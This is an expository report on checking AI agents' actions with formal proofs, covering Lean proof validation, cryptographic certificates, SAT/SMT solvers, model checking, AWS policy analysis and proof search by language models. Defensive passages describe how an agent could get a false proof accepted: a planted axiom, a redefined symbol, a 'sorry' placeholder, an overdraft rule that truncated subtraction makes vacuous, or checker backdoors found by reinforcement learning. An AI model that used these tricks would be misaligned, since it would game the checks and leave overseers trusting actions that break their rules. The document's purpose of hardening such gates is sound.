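A hostile agent could send proofs that keep the gate busy while other requests wait, so the gate needs to limit the size of each proof and the time and memory it uses to check one. Axiom's *comparator*, an online service for checking Lean proofs, lets users set such limits, and the example in its instructions uses about 4 gigabytes and two minutes. A timeout, like a solver's "unknown", leaves open whether the action obeys the rules, so the gate should block the action. Lean Kernel Arena likewise counts a timeout as declining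 a test, not as a wrong answer. The agent can often make a proof quicker to check, though longer, by spelling out steps that it had left for the checker to calculate.

### Succinct cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can make the check short even when the underlying evidence is long. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a compact certificate to each important action. The receiving system could then check the certificate without seeing all the evidence or repeating the agent's calculations.

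The method first turns a rule into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is 0 exactly when x and y are equal. "And" becomes addition, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is 0 only if both are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if either number is 0.

Suppose that an agent may pay only account 17, in currency 1 or 2. For account r and currency c, the rule becomes

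(r − 17)² + (c − 1)² × (c − 2)²

A payment to account 17 in currency 2 gives 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, so it complies. A payment to account 18 in the same currency gives 1, which breaks the rule. Comparisons such as "at most 100" need a separate kind of test, and so do longer calculations. For those, Gabbay arranges the evidence in a table. Each column records one step and includes a pointer to the step it depends on, so the table contains the complete derivation as well as the final answer.

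Cryptographic proof systems can then encode the table as polynomials. This makes the check short, because two different polynomials of degree at most a million can agree at no more than a million points. Suppose the agent has committed itself to two such polynomials that it says are identical, and the checker compares them at one point chosen at random from 2^128 possibilities. If the polynomials differ, the chance of missing this is less than 1 in 10^32, so one comparison can replace a million. Practical systems need further cryptography to stop the agent from changing its polynomials after learning which point the checker chose. Some also hide the evidence, so a customer could prove that they can afford a payment without revealing their bank balance.

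In Gabbay's proposal, a decision about an action takes four steps:

1. The system's operator fixes the rule.
2. A compiler combines the rule with the public details of the action and turns the result into an equation.
3. The agent, or a prover working for it, produces a certificate that some evidence satisfies the equation.
4. The receiving system checks the certificate and refuses the action if the check fails.

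The certificate identifies the rule version, the action and the proof system's settings. It shows only that the compiled rule holds. It doesn't show that the rule was sensible, that the compiler translated it correctly, or that the settings were chosen properly, so all three become part of the trusted base. The guarantee also becomes very slightly uncertain and depends on assumptions about which calculations are too hard for a forger.

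The prover must now encode all of the evidence as well as find it. Gabbay leaves measuring this extra work to future research, and the proposal is still a design, with no working system for agents. It would help little with a spending limit, where an ordinary proof takes milliseconds to check. It looks more useful when the evidence is very long or private, or when many parties need to check it.

### Accepting a proof from a hostile author

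The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or attack the system. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. A gate that receives proofs from an agent should therefore take precautions that a mathematician working alone can skip:

1. Write the obligation in a file that the agent can't change.
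2. List all the axioms the proof relies on, and compare them with an approved list.
3. Reject the proof if any part of it is a placeholder.
4. Build the proof in isolation, and check the result again in a clean environment.
5. Run a second checker that different people wrote, and require both to accept.

If the agent supplies both the statement and the proof, it can prove something that only looks like the obligation. Redefining a symbol might be enough. Comparator, a 2025 tool for Lean, prevents this by checking the untrusted solution against a trusted "challenge" file that contains the statement. It accepts the solution only if the solution's theorem matches the one in the challenge.

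A checker accepts axioms without proof. If an agent could add the axiom "every payment complies with the budget", it could prove any payment safe in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three of the axioms it may print belong to Lean's standard logic and are harmless.

Any axiom beyond the three standard ones needs a reason. Koomullil's framework counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and each of its axioms is either standard or an assumption declared by name. Of the framework's 46 checked results, 17 use no axioms. Some of the others assume that a language tool has correctly recognised when two sentences mean the same thing. It is reasonable to declare this assumption openly, and an owner can then decide whether to rely on it.

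People can leave a gap in a proof and come back to it later by writing a placeholder, which in Lean is usually the word "sorry". The editor warns about a placeholder in the theorem itself, but it still marks the theorem as approved if the gap is in an earlier result the theorem uses. The list of axioms the theorem depends on shows the gap in both cases, because Lean treats an unfinished proof as a special axiom.

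The list also reveals a shortcut for long calculations, in which Lean compiles the calculation and runs it at full speed instead of having the kernel work through it. This makes the compiler part of the trusted base, and external checkers can't repeat the calculation because they can't access the compiler. According to The Lean Language Reference, proofs that need the strictest checking must avoid this shortcut. A gate that follows this advice will have to allow more time for proofs by calculation.

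Isolation is necessary because a Lean file is a program as well as a proof, and building it can run the author's code with all the permissions of the user's account. If that code takes over the machine, any later check there provides little assurance. An older tool, lean4checker, sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches bugs and simple tricks, but it assumes that the stored files have a valid structure. Comparator builds the proof inside a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and checks that data outside the sandbox, where the author's code can't reach. In an online discussion of Lean Kernel Arena, Breitner, Henson and Hanson (2026) note that its checkers also receive only exported proofs, in a format designed to encode text safely.

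A second checker guards against faults in the first. Comparator can run nanoda, a checker written in Rust and developed independently of Lean's official kernel. If the gate requires both checkers to accept, a false statement can get through only if both wrongly accept the same proof.

Two checkers are less likely to both be wrong than one is, but separate programs can share a mistake. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena was testing 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The official checker and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine others accepted at least one, and six of those nine accepted the same one, although two of the six were a fast and a slow version of one program. An owner should therefore pick a second checker with a good record on invalid proofs, and check how much code it shares with the first.

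Even with all five precautions, the gate still relies on the sandbox, the code that connects the tools, and the two checkers not sharing a fault. An early description of Comparator, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, warned that nobody had yet independently tested the tool's resistance to malicious input. The Lean Language Reference reserves the full procedure for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes and AI systems that may not share their users' goals. A spending agent with access to a company's accounts is close enough to the second case to justify the full procedure, especially since it can run automatically.

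### What no checker can supply

A checker can't tell whether the obligation means what its author intended, and formal languages contain some surprises. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose an owner wants to prevent overdrafts and writes the rule

balance − payment ≥ 0

using natural numbers. The statement is true for every payment, however large. An agent could prove that it may spend a million with three in the account, and any number of independent checkers would correctly accept the proof. Writing the rule as payment ≤ balance fixes the problem, but somebody has to notice it first. The Lean Language Reference recommends examining the statement and every definition it refers to whenever there is doubt about its meaning.

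Checkers also can't establish that their own logic is trustworthy. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. People therefore have to accept the logic on other grounds, such as long use without a contradiction. A related theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes it hard for an agent to approve an improved successor. Suppose both agents act only when they can prove in the same logic that an action is safe. The first agent could approve the successor in advance by proving, for every action, that if the logic proves the action safe, then it is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only if it can already prove P. The first agent could therefore give this general approval only if it could already prove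 every possible action safe, including the dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. The agent could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, but repeating this would leave each generation able to prove less than the one before. A gate that stays in place avoids the problem by checking each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, so nobody has to approve them all in advance.

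## Finding a proof with solvers and exhaustive search

A checker can do nothing until somebody supplies a proof. Suppose the proof is ten steps long and a prover has 20 possible steps to choose from at each point. Checking the proof means checking ten steps, but finding it by exhaustive search could mean trying all 20^10 sequences, or about 10^13. At a million sequences a second, trying them all would take about four months, or six and a half years if the proof had one more step.

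Good provers avoid most of this work by discarding duplicates and working backwards from the goal, but no known method avoids it for every statement. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore leave the search to the agent, however much computing it takes.

### When a search may never end

First-order logic can express statements about every object, or some object, and about relations between objects. Such a statement is valid if it is true whatever the objects and relations are. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid statement has a proof, so a program that works through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it is valid. First-order validity is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that the search always ends if the statement is valid but may run forever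 if it isn't.

For example, suppose a prover has these assumptions about a company:

- Ann can approve payments.
- Everyone who can approve payments has a superior who can also approve payments.
- If x is y's superior and y is z's superior, then x is z's superior.

Suppose everyone in a company has a superior, and the superior of a person's superior is also that person's superior. If the company has finitely many people, somebody must be their own superior, because a chain of superiors that starts with Ann must eventually return to someone already in it. But the assumptions don't limit the number of people, and in an endless chain nobody has to be their own superior. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, and a prover could go on deriving facts about Ann's superior, that person's superior and so on forever. An owner can avoid this by listing the employees, which leaves only finitely many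 cases to try.

Arithmetic with multiplication is worse, because even a true statement may have no proof. Suppose some sound system of axioms could prove or disprove every statement about whole numbers. We could then decide any statement by searching for a proof of it and a proof of its negation side by side until one search finished. Since no program can decide all these statements, both searches must run forever for some of them. Either such a statement or its negation is true, so at least one truth has no proof in the system. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

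Owners can often keep this kind of multiplication out of their obligations. For example, if a rule multiplies price by quantity and the gate has the actual price, say 12, then 12 × q is the sum of twelve q's, and the statement belongs to the decidable arithmetic of sums and comparisons.

### Gödel's question about short proofs

Limiting proof length guarantees that the search ends, since there are only finitely many texts with at most n symbols. In the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), Gödel asked how long such a search has to take. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the best possible machine needs to decide whether the hardest formula has a proof of n symbols. Gödel stated that φ(n) must grow at least in proportion to n. If it grew only like n or n², a machine could replace all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. People would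 pick an n so large that there would be no point in thinking further if the machine found nothing. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) goes through the letter's argument.

Gödel thought this "completely within the realm of possibility". He knew of no stronger lower bound on φ(n), and mathematicians had already found similarly large savings over trial and error in other finite problems.

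*On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves Gödel's lower limit with an argument similar to the one behind the halting problem. For any machine M that is supposed to decide very quickly whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols, Buss constructs a formula that means "M does not answer yes to this formula within a certain number of steps". If M answers yes in that time, the formula is false and has no proof, so M is wrong. If M doesn't, the formula is true, and Buss shows that it has a proof of at most n symbols, which M has missed.

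Buss also proved that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, which combines statements using only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". A problem is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is the proof, and the size includes n. The problem is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time.

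P versus NP is the open question of whether all these problems also have polynomial-time solutions. If the running time grew as slowly as Gödel hoped, the answer would be yes. Buss argues in the 2021 talk that this is unlikely, because mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together, and some of that difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length. On this view, no machine can reliably answer those questions quickly. The premise that mathematics is inherently difficult looks weaker now that AI models have found proofs that experts had missed. But a machine that finds some hard proofs may still be unable to determine that a statement has no short proof, which Gödel's machine would have to do.

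The result depends on counting symbols. *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss, 1991) showed that, in a standard system of first-order logic, it is undecidable whether a formula has a proof within a given number of lines. A single line can be arbitrarily long, so a limit on lines still leaves infinitely many possible proofs. An owner who wants every search to end should therefore limit the size of the proof file rather than the number of steps.

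### True statements with only long proofs

Even a prover that always found the shortest proof immediately would be slow if that proof were enormous. Buss explains that logicians can deliberately construct statements with such long proofs. One example, for a formal system of arithmetic, is the statement "this system has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this statement in a suitable version of the system has at least about n/(log n)² symbols. If n is 10^1000, the statement fits on a page, but its proof is too long for anyone to write out.

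Armin Haken found a much more ordinary example in 1985, in *The Intractability of Resolution*. Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". To prove a statement, a prover assumes the opposite and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

Haken considered the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Suppose an agent has to show that 21 jobs can't run at the same time on 20 machines that take one job each. There are 420 yes-or-no questions of the form "does job i run on machine j?" The problem has 21 conditions requiring each job to run somewhere and 4,200 forbidding two particular jobs to share a particular machine. People see the answer at once by counting. Haken proved that a resolution proof can't take this shortcut, and that the number of steps it needs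 grows exponentially with the number of machines. **No search for resolution proofs can be quick here, however well it chooses its steps.**

This matters in practice because the main method in modern SAT solvers, described below, produces resolution proofs. The same problem may be easy in another proof system. Suppose we represent each question by a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The 21 jobs require these variables to sum to at least 21, but the 20 machines allow a sum of at most 20. Adding up the conditions gives 21 ≤ 20, which is false. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that resolution has short proofs of the principle if it may introduce names for new combinations of facts.

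Nobody knows whether any proof system has short proofs of every true propositional statement. *The Lengths of Proofs*, a handbook chapter, treats such questions as part of complexity theory, because a proof system is in effect an algorithm that guesses a proof and then checks it. Haken's result shows an owner that a search may fail because the obligation is written in the wrong language, and more computing power will then help very little.

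### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

The standard problem for measuring search is 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes it as a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. One rule might be that switch 1 or switch 3 must be on unless switch 2 is off. The question is whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are 2^100 settings, or about 10^30. In August 2026, the best proved running time was about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). For 100 switches that is roughly 4 × 10^11, far smaller than 10^30, but the running time still grows exponentially with n.

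Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this exponential growth is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant δ > 0, 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Hundreds of later results about the difficulty of other problems rely on it.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had refuted the hypothesis. Both algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, in time

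2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The fraction in the exponent grows more slowly than δn for every constant δ > 0. The running time is still longer than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean checked OpenAI's proof for a slightly weaker time bound that is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

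Dias and Lima illustrate one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. If the rules had no switch in common, we could count the solutions to each separately and multiply, but both mention switch 2. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend,

(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

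where T works like a dial. At T = 0 this is the original puzzle. As T changes, the calculation that counts the solutions gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, giving 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, and following it back to T = 0 gives the correct count of 5. In large puzzles the line becomes a more complicated curve, and the algorithm has to combine information from several positions of the dial.

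None of this makes solvers faster in practice. OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant in its bound. Dias and Lima calculate that, if the constant is 3, the algorithm is guaranteed to outperform an exhaustive search only on puzzles with more than about 10^126 switches, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones. For puzzles with as many rules as switches, the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm is better only above about 2^33858 rules. Majdoddin improved the algorithm and lowered this threshold to about 2^420, or around 10^126. Better constants alone can't close the gap, because Majdoddin also shows that, for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below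 about 2^6000 switches. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost all people.

Even most of the theory still holds in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for inputs of length L and any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it. For example, if researchers had translated 3-SAT into a problem to show that it takes about 2^√L steps, the older hypothesis would still rule out 2^(L^(1/2−ε)) steps.

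Worst-case formulas are a poor guide to how solvers perform in practice. Solvers regularly settle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of switches because they can exploit the structure in those problems, but they can get stuck on a small pigeonhole problem. An owner learns more from running a solver on typical obligations than from these exponents.

### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver determines whether some combination of yes-or-no facts satisfies a list of conditions. Suppose a company wants every file that an agent sends out to be both scanned and encrypted, and the owner wants to know whether the rules let any file out at all. The solver looks for a file that meets these conditions:

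1. The file leaves by email or by upload.
2. If it leaves by email, it has clearance.
3. If it leaves by upload, it has clearance.
4. If it has clearance, the scanner has read it.
5. If it has clearance, it is encrypted.
6. If it is encrypted, the scanner has not read it.

No condition settles a fact by itself, so the solver tries "the file leaves by email". Condition 2 then gives the file clearance, condition 4 means that the scanner has read it, and condition 5 means that it is encrypted. This contradicts condition 6. The solver traces the contradiction back and finds that clearance alone was enough to cause it, whichever way the file leaves. It therefore adds a new condition:

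7. The file does not have clearance.

The solver withdraws its guess and continues with the longer list. Conditions 2 and 7 rule out email, conditions 3 and 7 rule out upload, and condition 1 then fails. The solver made no guesses this time, so it can return "unsat". The rules allow no file to leave, so the owner has to change one of them, perhaps by having files scanned before encryption.

The learned condition makes this method useful because it ruled out upload without a separate attempt. In a problem with thousands of facts, one such condition can rule out a huge number of combinations. SAT solvers suit obligations that depend on finitely many facts, such as conflicts between permissions, missing approvals and the effects of a fixed number of actions.

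Checking rules about amounts of money requires an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines a SAT solver with programs for particular subjects, such as arithmetic and text. The SAT part treats each comparison, such as f ≤ 5 or 90 + f > 100, as a statement that is either true or false, and picks a combination of these values. The arithmetic part then tests whether any numbers fit that combination. If none do, it returns a small set of comparisons that can't all hold, and the SAT part excludes every combination containing that set. The two parts repeat this until they find a violation or rule out every combination.

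SMT solvers suit budgets, refund limits and access rules, which combine many cases with simple arithmetic. They are more likely to return "unknown" when a proof obligation multiplies variables together, or when its assumptions contain "for every" and the solver must use heuristics to choose which objects to apply them to.

### First-order provers

Rules about delegation often apply to any number of people and agents. Suppose a company has the rule "if x may approve refunds and x delegates to y, then y may approve refunds". The owner may approve refunds, the owner has delegated to Ann, and Ann has delegated to the agent. To prove that the agent may approve refunds, a first-order prover adds the opposite assumption and looks for a contradiction:

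1. The agent may not approve refunds. (The opposite of the goal.)
2. Nobody who delegates to the agent may approve refunds. (From 1 and the rule, with y = the agent.)
3. Ann may not approve refunds. (From 2, since Ann has delegated to the agent.)
4. Nobody who delegates to Ann may approve refunds. (From 3 and the rule, with y = Ann.)
5. The owner may not approve refunds. (From 4, since the owner has delegated to Ann.)

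Line 5 contradicts the assumption about the owner, so the goal follows. The prover found the right values for x and y by matching the pattern of one statement against another, a process called unification, so it didn't have to list everybody in the company.

Provers such as Vampire and E repeat this kind of step over a growing collection of statements. If they never postpone a possible step forever, the search is complete. The collection can grow very quickly, so the provers favour short statements and discard those that others already cover. These provers suit general rules about roles, relationships and chains of responsibility, but they are weaker on arithmetic and often fail to stop when the goal is false.

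### Model checkers and inductive invariants

Model checkers, which Webster and colleagues used on an aircraft's decision-making agent, search through a system's states instead of lines of a proof. The simplest kind starts from the initial state, adds every state that one action can reach, then repeats from each new state. If the search runs out of new states without finding a violation, the rule always holds.

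For example, suppose the agent's bank lets it hold money for a payment before spending it. Let s be the amount spent and h the amount on hold, both 0 at the start. The agent has two actions, each with an amount a that is at least 0:

- Hold a: permitted if s + h + a ≤ 100. This adds a to h.
- Settle a: permitted if a ≤ h. This subtracts a from h and adds it to s.

The rule is s ≤ 100. If all amounts are whole euros, the agent can reach 5,151 states, and a model checker can visit them almost instantly. If amounts are in cents, there are about 50 million states. Two such independent accounts have about 2.5 × 10^15 combinations, which is too many to visit one by one. If amounts can be any fraction, the number of states is infinite.

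Bounded model checking describes k actions in a row as one formula, without listing the states, and uses a SAT or SMT solver to look for a violation within those actions. It is good at finding mistakes that need only a few actions. Finding no violation within ten actions doesn't rule out one on the eleventh, unless a separate argument shows that ten actions are enough to reach every state.

Proving the rule for any number of actions requires induction. A condition is inductive if it holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it. The rule s ≤ 100 is true in every state the agent can reach, but it isn't inductive. For example, the state s = 90, h = 50 satisfies the rule, but the agent may then settle 50, which would raise s to 140. The agent can never reach this state, because it could not have placed the hold. But the condition s ≤ 100 doesn't rule the state out, so the proof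 fails.

The solution is to strengthen the condition to

h ≥ 0 and s + h ≤ 100

This one is inductive:

1. At the start, h = 0 and s + h = 0, so the condition holds.
2. Holding a adds a non-negative amount to h, and the permission requires the new value of s + h to be at most 100.
3. Settling a leaves s + h unchanged, and h stays at or above 0 because a ≤ h.
4. Since h ≥ 0, s can't exceed s + h, so s ≤ 100.

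Checking these four lines is easy, but somebody had to think of using s + h. One way to automate this step is Houdini, a tool Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino developed in 2001. It starts with a list of candidate conditions and repeatedly removes those that fail. Suppose the list contains s + h ≤ 100, h ≥ 0 and s ≤ h. The condition s ≤ h holds at the start but fails after the agent holds 50 and then settles it, so Houdini removes that condition. The other two survive and together prove the rule. The method works only if the list includes the conditions the proof needs.

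Another method, IC3, which Aaron Bradley introduced in 2011, learns from failed attempts. It would start from the troublesome state, s = 90 and h = 50, and work backwards. Holding can't produce a total s + h of 140, and settling can produce it only from another state with the same total. Since the starting total is 0, the troublesome state is unreachable. The method then tries to rule out a larger group of states for the same reason, and with luck it rules out every state with a total above 100.

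No method finds a suitable invariant for every system with infinitely many states. But candidates can come from any source, because a wrong one fails the check. Invariants suit rules that must hold throughout a long and unpredictable series of actions, including spending limits, bans on gaining extra privileges, and secrecy rules like those Sistla and colleagues proved for coding agents.

### Amazon's access policies

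The largest use of solvers to check permissions is probably at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Its customers write policies that specify who may take which actions on which files and machines. A tool called Zelkova translates these policies into formulas for SMT solvers. John Backes, Pauline Bolignano and colleagues described it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), when AWS was already using it many millions of times a day. In *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), Neha Rungta reported that use had grown from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years.

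A typical question is whether a new policy permits anything that the old one didn't. The solver looks for a request q such that

the new policy allows q, and the old policy does not allow q

Suppose an engineer changes a read permission from "orders/\*" to "orders\*", where the star stands for any text. The solver can return "orders-archive/salaries" as a file that only the new policy exposes. If the solver returns "unsat" for a change, the new policy allows no request that the old one denied, however many files the customer has or later adds.

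Backes and colleagues note that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard in the worst case as every problem in NP. The solvers still work in practice because real policies are mostly short and each question concerns one request at a time. AWS also built common questions into the tool, such as whether a policy lets the general public read a customer's files, so most customers don't have to write a formal specification.

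Amazon went further with Cedar, a newer policy language whose designers left out features, such as loops, that would make analysis unreliable. Joseph Cutler and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024) that every policy has an exact translation into logic, so the analysis neither misses a violation nor reports one that can't occur. They also modeled Cedar in Lean and proved properties of its design.

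This precision applies to single requests. Sistla and colleagues point out that Cedar's decisions don't account for earlier events. A Cedar policy would therefore miss the copied inventory in their example, unless other software tracked the copying and supplied the new facts. Even with a perfect analysis of its access policy, a company could still need an invariant about sequences of actions.

### Looking for a counterexample at the same time

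When an obligation is false, a prover can spend all its time looking for a proof that doesn't exist, so it makes sense to run a second program that looks for a counterexample and to stop both when either succeeds. If the agent tries to pay 36 from the account that has already spent 60, a program that tests extreme values immediately finds the counterexample, a fee of 5. An SMT solver often does both jobs in one search, but first-order provers and invariant methods usually benefit from a separate program that tries small cases, such as companies with two employees or sequences of three actions.

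If the obligation has a proof or a finite counterexample, running a complete search for each in parallel will eventually find one. The example of Ann's superiors has neither, because the conclusion is false only when the chain of superiors is endless, so both searches could run forever.

A counterexample is also much more useful to an agent than a failed search. It can show the agent that the payment is 1 unit too large, or show the owner that a rule has an unintended consequence. Somebody should still check that the situation can occur. The state with 90 spent and 50 on hold is a counterexample to the claim that s ≤ 100 is inductive, but it doesn't show that the agent can overspend. To show that, the program would have to supply a complete series of permitted actions from the start, which a simple simulator can replay.

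### Getting a proof out of the solver

If a solver supplies a proof with its "unsat" answer, a gate can check the proof instead of trusting the solver. For a SAT solver, the list of learned conditions can serve as the proof. In the example about outgoing files, the proof is the single line "the file does not have clearance". A checker confirms this line by assuming the file has clearance and applying conditions 4, 5 and 6 until they conflict. It then adds the line to the original conditions and confirms that the remaining conditions conflict too. The checker never has to guess, so it can be far simpler than the solver.

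Evidence for arithmetic claims can be similarly short. To show that no fee f is both above 10 and at most 5, the solver only has to specify which inequalities to add. Rewriting f > 10 as −f < −10 and adding f ≤ 5 gives 0 < −5, which is false. In larger problems, the solver also supplies a number to multiply each inequality by. Finding those numbers may take a long search, but the proof checker only has to multiply and add. A model checker can supply an invariant as evidence, and the proof checker then confirms that the invariant holds at the start, that every action preserves it and that it implies the rule.

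Lean can use outside solvers in this way. Its bv_decide procedure handles statements about binary numbers of fixed length by running a SAT solver and checking the resulting proof. However, it runs the check with compiled code, the same shortcut that is not allowed under strict gates. *Lean-SMT* (Abdalrhman Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) takes a slower but stricter approach, rebuilding proofs from cvc5 as ordinary Lean proofs for the kernel to check.

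A solver proves only the formula it receives, so a faulty translation could turn a false obligation into a true formula that is easy to prove. Rebuilding the proof in Lean removes this risk because the kernel then checks a proof of the original obligation. If the gate instead accepts the solver's own proof format, the translation program is part of the trusted base.

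## Finding a proof with language models

Solvers search by fixed methods, so they can miss a short proof that needs a step those methods don't produce. In the example of payments on hold, that step was to consider the sum s + h. A language model can often guess such a step because its training data contains many similar proofs. It also makes many wrong guesses, so it works in a loop with a proof checker. For the rule that the amount spent, s, never exceeds 100, the loop might go like this:

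1. The model proposes s ≤ 100 as the invariant.
2. The checker returns an error for the action of settling a payment of a, because s + a ≤ 100 doesn't follow from s ≤ 100 and a ≤ h.
3. The model proposes s + h ≤ 100 instead.
4. The checker accepts both actions but returns a new error: s ≤ 100 doesn't follow from s + h ≤ 100, since h might be negative.
5. The model adds h ≥ 0, and the checker accepts the whole proof.

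*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) ran a loop of this kind on a large scale. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The model fills the gaps in a prepared file, a filter looks for known ways of cheating, and the checker tests the completed file. If either finds a fault, the error messages go back to the model, which gets five attempts on most tasks.

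Trying several proofs at once widens the search. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models write eight separate proofs of each statement and repair each failed one up to three times. For each repair, the model received the error message, the faulty lines and the proof state, which lists the facts available at that point and the goal still to prove.

Long proofs need another layer, in which a planner states intermediate results, or lemmas, and sub-agents try to prove them. *Lea* (2026) describes a system that records which lemmas depend on which and can give each sub-agent its own folder, a limited number of turns and a list of permitted tools. *Maestro* (2026) separates the agent that writes a program from the ones that prove it correct. The coding agent is instructed to put correctness and efficiency first, and to consider ease of proof only when choosing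 between equally good designs.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one person directing parallel agents moved the verified C compiler CompCert into Lean in about six weeks. Dividing such a project among agents creates its own difficulties because the parts depend on one another, even when they are in different files. Many agents can build on a poor definition before anyone notices the problem.

### Why the model can be unreliable

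A model can fail most of the time without making the accepted proofs any less trustworthy. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing a valid proof, 20 attempts have about an 88% chance of producing at least one, and the failed attempts use up only time and money.

Tests offer less protection than a sound checker. Suppose an owner accepts any program that passes a set of tests, and 1% of wrong programs pass. If the model gets 10% of programs right, about 8% of the accepted ones are wrong. On a harder task, where it gets only one program in a thousand right, 91% of the accepted ones are wrong. With a sound checker, none of the accepted programs are wrong, however hard the task is.

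The checker does have to be sound, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a false proof accepted. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Lean quotes, warns that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". To block such tricks, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) freezes the statement before the model starts, then applies an acceptance procedure like the one described earlier.

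### The statement still needs a person

None of this helps if the model also chooses what to prove. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes an experiment in which a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. This is useful to know, but a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. The Lean version also passed zlib's test suite, which is better evidence that it compresses data.

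Specifications like this are fairly common. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between formal languages, and had to watch for translations that replaced a demanding condition with one that is always true. In a random sample, they still found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some of these errors came from the translation, and others were already in the human-written originals. Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey reported on Sergey's blog, Proofs and Intuitions, in May 2026 that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak. They found the weak ones by automatic testing, which takes much less effort than trying to prove that a specification is strong enough.

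A model can still draft the statement if somebody else reviews it. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes this arrangement for the company's main cryptographic library. People review the main properties and the formal versions of the published standards, while agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties. A weak intermediate property does no harm, because the checker rejects the main proof if the property doesn't support it.

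### From olympiad problems to software

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, was an early success for this approach. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that it combines a language model with AlphaZero, the learning method behind the company's chess and Go programs. AlphaProof chooses proof steps instead of game moves.

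With help from a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. But Quach (2024) reports in *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest* that one solution took three days, while contestants have two days for all six problems.

When Bursuc and colleagues tested off-the-shelf language models in September 2025 on vericoding, which means writing code and proving that it meets a formal specification, the models completed 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the routine reasoning to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model has to assemble more of the proof itself. The three sets of tasks also differed, so the difference in language doesn't fully account for the gap. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the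 models' success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

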